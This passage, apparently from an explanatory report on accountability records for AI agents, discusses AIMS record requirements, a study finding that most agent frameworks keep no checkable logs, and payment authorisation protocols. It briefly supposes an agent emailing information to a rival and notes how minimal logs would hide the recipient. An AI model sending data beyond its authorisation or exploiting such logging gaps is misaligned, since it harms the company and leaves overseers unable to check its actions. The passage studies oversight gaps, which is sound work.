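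AIMS requires tamper-evident records. According to Zhao, these must include the action an agent requested but don't have to include details such as the recipient. A log that met only these requirements could show that the agent had sent an email, but not that it went to a rival.

There is little evidence that companies have adopted any of this for ordinary agents. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three had only a log that the software wrote about itself, and the other thirteen lacked even that. Companies may add their own gateways and outside logs, which a study of frameworks would not detect.

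Records of who authorised an agent are further developed for payments. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a Google protocol that records a user's permission for an agent's purchase as a signed mandate tied to the contents of the transaction, and a Visa protocol that lets merchants verify an agent's identity. Merchants have good reason to ask for such proof, because a customer who says the agent bought the wrong thing may want a refund. A buyer who receives a rival's price list has no reason to ask whether anyone authorised its release, so the company that could lose its secrets would have to demand the proof.

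Nobody seems to have tested whether better records would make people more careful or more honest. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) leaves it to future field experiments to test whether people behave differently when an audit trail exists.
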